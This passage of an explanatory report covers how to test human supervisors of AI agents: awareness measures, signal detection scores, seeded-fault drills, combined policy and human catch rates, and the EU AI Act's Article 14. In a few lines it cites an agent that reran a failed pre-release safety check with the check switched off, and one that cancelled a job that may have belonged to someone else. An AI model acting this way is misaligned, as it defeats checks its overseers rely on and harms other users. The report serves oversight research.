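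A supervisor with a high score is therefore somewhat more likely to do well, which isn't enough to certify her. Moens and colleagues also found little good evidence that SAGAT scores are consistent. SAGAT seems better for comparing two dashboards across a group than for deciding whether one person is fit for the job.

### Ratings, eyes and heartbeats

In most of the studies that Moens and colleagues cover, people's ratings of their own awareness had no significant correlation with SAGAT or SPAM, though such ratings are much easier to collect. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people who get a good result may rate their awareness highly even when it was poor. The programmers who missed silent defects were similarly confident.

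Before that experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without checking. Some had done so deliberately, but others noticed only when something went wrong. One said an article the AI had invented "snapped me out of it". A questionnaire at the end of a shift will therefore miss lapses that supervisors haven't noticed.

Workload ratings, in which supervisors score things like mental demand and time pressure, can show that a fleet is too large before mistakes appear. A low score may mean that the workload is manageable, or that the supervisor is approving everything without reading it.

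Eye tracking can show whether a supervisor looked at the line of a prompt that named the database, but not whether she understood it. Moens and colleagues describe ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant, and only four found a significant correlation. Heart rate also changes with workload and needs time to settle, so it is of little use for judging a ten-second decision. Three studies of brain activity all found a link with awareness, but three are too few to base a test on. For now, these signals are more useful for learning why people missed a fault than for deciding who passes.

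Testers need to score the quality of a supervisor's response as well as its speed, because takeover research shows that a fast response can be a poor one. In a drill based on the stuck data transfer, the tester could record when the developer gave her first command, whether it protected the data, and how many of her commands she later had to reverse.

### Detection rate and false alarms

A supervisor's detection rate means little without her *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless requests she refuses, because she could detect every danger by refusing every request. *Signal detection theory* uses both rates to separate misses that happen because she can't tell dangerous requests from harmless ones from misses that happen because she needs very strong evidence before she refuses.

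The theory assumes that every request gives her some impression of danger, and that she refuses when the impression is above her threshold. Dangerous requests give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages is called *d′* ("d prime"), and *c* shows where her threshold lies:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

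Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84 and 5 percent becomes −1.64. A *d′* of 0 means she is guessing, and a positive *c* means she leans towards approving.

Suppose four supervisors each judge 50 dangerous and 200 harmless requests.

| Supervisor | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
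|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 (80%) | 40 (20%) | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ben | 25 (50%) | 10 (5%) | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Chloe | 40 (80%) | 10 (5%) | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Dev | 25 (50%) | 100 (50%) | 0 | 0 |

Ana and Chloe have the same detection rate, as do Ben and Dev, but the rate alone doesn't show how well each of them tells danger from safety. Ben does this about as well as Ana and would catch nearly as much if he refused more readily. His manager could tell him that a wrong refusal does little harm. That advice wouldn't help Dev, who is guessing and needs training or better information.

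The same calculation helps explain the experiment in which 80 volunteers judged agents' requests using four kinds of prompt. Between the least and the most informative prompt, *d′* rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 and *c* fell from about 0.8 to 0.2. The most informative prompt helped people tell the requests apart, but also made them more willing to refuse.

This matters for test design because people raise their threshold for refusing when danger is rare. Ana caught 80 percent of the dangerous requests in a test where one request in five was dangerous. If she became as reluctant to refuse as Claude Code's users, who reject about 3 percent of prompts, she would catch only 42 percent with the same ability (a *d′* of 1.68).

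The testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, but Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused safe ones. Without that false-alarm rate, we can't tell how much of their failure came from being unable to recognize danger and how much from being reluctant to refuse.

### A test plan

A test should copy the conditions of the job, starting with how rare faults are. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a game in which people judged an agent's commands over 40,000 plays. They missed about a third of the threats, while Anthropic's testers missed 86 percent. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the game used different commands and some were ambiguous. But the players presumably expected threats, while the testers didn't know what the study was measuring. A company that announces a test and fills it with faults will probably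 get a miss rate closer to the game's.

The faults should also look like real ones. Anthropic lists examples from its own records that are subtler than a command to erase a whole disk. An agent told to "cancel my job" picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. The command itself looks normal, so a supervisor has to compare it with the instruction to spot the fault. Another agent failed a safety check before a release and tried again with the check switched off.

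Seeded cases should arrive at random times, including the last hour of a shift, when people are likely to catch less. Some should arrive while other requests are waiting. For example, the tester could send a request for a dangerous deletion just after two agents have sent urgent questions, then check whether the developer reads it as carefully as one that arrives alone.

Tests should use the full fleet, because people who do well with four agents may not manage eight. Crandall and Cummings found that their predictions of how a team would perform at other sizes were poor unless they measured all three of these: how much a vehicle gained from the person's attention, how it did without attention, and how well the person chose which vehicle to help. A tester should therefore record which request the supervisor opened first, as well as what she answered.

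A realistic fault rate makes it difficult to show each supervisor enough faults. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a supervisor would have to read 50,000 prompts to see 50 dangerous ones, which takes about 69 hours at 5 seconds each. If one in 50 is dangerous, she needs to read only 2,500, which takes about three and a half hours that a company could spread over several shifts. She will probably do better at this higher rate than in real work, so her result is best treated as an upper limit on her performance there.

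Far fewer cases won't separate good supervisors from poor ones. Suppose the company wants to accept people who catch 80 percent and reject those who catch 60 percent.

| Test | 80% supervisor passes | 60% supervisor passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases, pass mark 7 | 88% | 38% |
| 50 cases, pass mark 35 | 97% | 10% |
| 50 cases, pass mark 40 | 58% | 0.2% |

The last row shows why the pass mark shouldn't equal the target rate. A supervisor whose true catch rate is 80 percent would fail that test four times in ten. The company has to choose the mark before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose one that its current staff can reach. It should also set a separate limit on false alarms, and it may want to weight cases by severity, so that missing a more harmful one counts for more. Anthropic graded harm in flagged sessions from 0, for something reversible on the user's own machine,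 to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company.

### Unannounced tests

If supervisors know when a test is coming, it measures their best effort, so the timing has to be secret. A company can still tell its staff that seeded cases will appear, what it will record and who will see the results. Knowing this may make supervisors more careful, but that care becomes part of their normal work if the tests never stop. If the company later ends the tests, its old results will no longer apply.

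The most serious side effect is that a supervisor may mistake a real emergency for a test. She should therefore treat every request as real. The system should identify a seeded case as soon as she answers it, and the company should suspend tests during an incident. Seeded cases also take time away from real ones. A remote operator handling a fake request can't help a car that is blocking an ambulance, so the company should run most tests of that job in a simulator.

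Once a supervisor has answered a fake request in live work, the system should show her the real request it replaced. It should also label fake requests as fake in its records, so that no one later counts them as incidents or trains an agent on them.

How a company uses the test results affects whether they stay reliable. If supervisors can lose a bonus over one miss, they will warn each other about known fakes and refuse anything doubtful, which raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Airports send screeners with poor results for more training, which seems a better model. When a whole team scores low, the cause is more likely to be the prompts, the workload or the shift length than carelessness. Gaze and heart data need more caution than answers do, because they can reveal details of a person's health that are unrelated to the job.

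### Combining the policy and the person

Testing the policy and the people separately can make a weak system look acceptable. Suppose the policy escalates 83 percent of dangerous cases, people recognise 80 percent of those, and 95 percent of answers arrive in time. The share stopped is

0.83 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.63

so about 37 percent still get through. If people recognise only 13.6 percent, about 89 percent get through even when every answer is in time.

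This illustration combines figures from different settings. The 83 percent comes from Anthropic's test of its checker on 52 overeager actions, and the uncertainty in that figure alone could put the 37 percent anywhere from 31 to 47. The 13.6 percent comes from testers who saw a long stream of unfiltered prompts, and people with a short, filtered queue would probably do better. The 80 and 95 percent are assumptions, and the calculation also assumes that a supervisor who recognises a danger always gives the right answer.

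The table shows what happens when each part of the system makes half as many mistakes.

| Change | Dangerous cases that get through, starting from 80% detection | Starting from 13.6% detection, all answers in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 89% |
| Policy misses half as many | 30% | 88% |
| People miss half as many | 29% | 53% |
| Half as many late answers | 35% | 89% |

Improving the policy helps almost as much as improving detection when supervisors are careful, but it achieves almost nothing when they are inattentive, because they approve most of the extra cases the policy finds. A company should measure all three rates before spending money to improve any of them.

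Sometimes it is easier to change the default so that actions stay blocked until the supervisor answers. Late answers then no longer let dangerous actions through, and the 37 percent in the first column falls to about 33 percent. Harmless actions also have to wait, so this default suits a coding agent better than a car in traffic.

The testers' experiment also contains a direct comparison on the same 1,053 commands, which avoids mixing settings. Anthropic reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked only 6 that the checker allowed. Since the checker blocked 937 in total, both caught 137. This allows a comparison of three arrangements, assuming that people's answers would stay the same:

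| Who can stop a command | Commands stopped |
|---|---|
| The checker alone | 937 (89%) |
| Either the checker or the person | 943 (90%) |
| The checker refers it to the person, who decides | 137 (13%) |

The last arrangement is by far the worst, although it sounds the most like human oversight. A person with the final say on everything the checker flags can release harmless commands that were blocked by mistake, but can also release dangerous ones and can't stop any that the checker missed. A reasonable compromise is to let one person release actions that are easy to undo and require a second person's approval for the rest.

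The formula also helps set the pass mark. If the company can accept 40 percent of dangerous cases getting through, its supervisors need a detection rate of 0.60 / (0.83 × 0.95), or about 76 percent. If it can accept only 20 percent, the required rate exceeds 100 percent, so no amount of training would be enough. The company would have to improve the policy or restrict what the agents can reach.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

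The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match the system's risk, autonomy and context. An agent that writes ordinary business software probably falls outside the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

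The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date of Article 14, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (listed in Annex III of the Act), and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of the regulated products they belong to (Annex I). Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

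Article 14 lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't prescribe a test for any of them, but the methods above could provide evidence.

| What overseers must be able to do | Test that could provide evidence |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Seeded faults at a realistic rate, plus SAGAT or SPAM questions |
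| Stay aware that they may rely on it too much | Seeded cases in which the system confidently recommends something wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Questions about handoff messages whose correct answers the tester knows |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Drills in which the right answer is to reject or undo its work |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | An unannounced stop drill, scored on time and on the state the system ends up in |

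The second requirement is the hardest to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of over-reliance. Awareness is also a weak goal, since a supervisor who passes a quiz on automation bias can still approve a dangerous command. Planting wrong recommendations among those she reviews tests whether she catches them.

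For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for purposes such as policing and border control. A provider could test the safeguard by seeding false matches and checking whether the second person examines the match or just repeats the first person's answer.

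Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so passing these tests wouldn't by itself prove compliance. A very poor result might be stronger evidence of noncompliance. If a provider's own tests showed that overseers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, the provider would struggle to argue that people could oversee the system "effectively".
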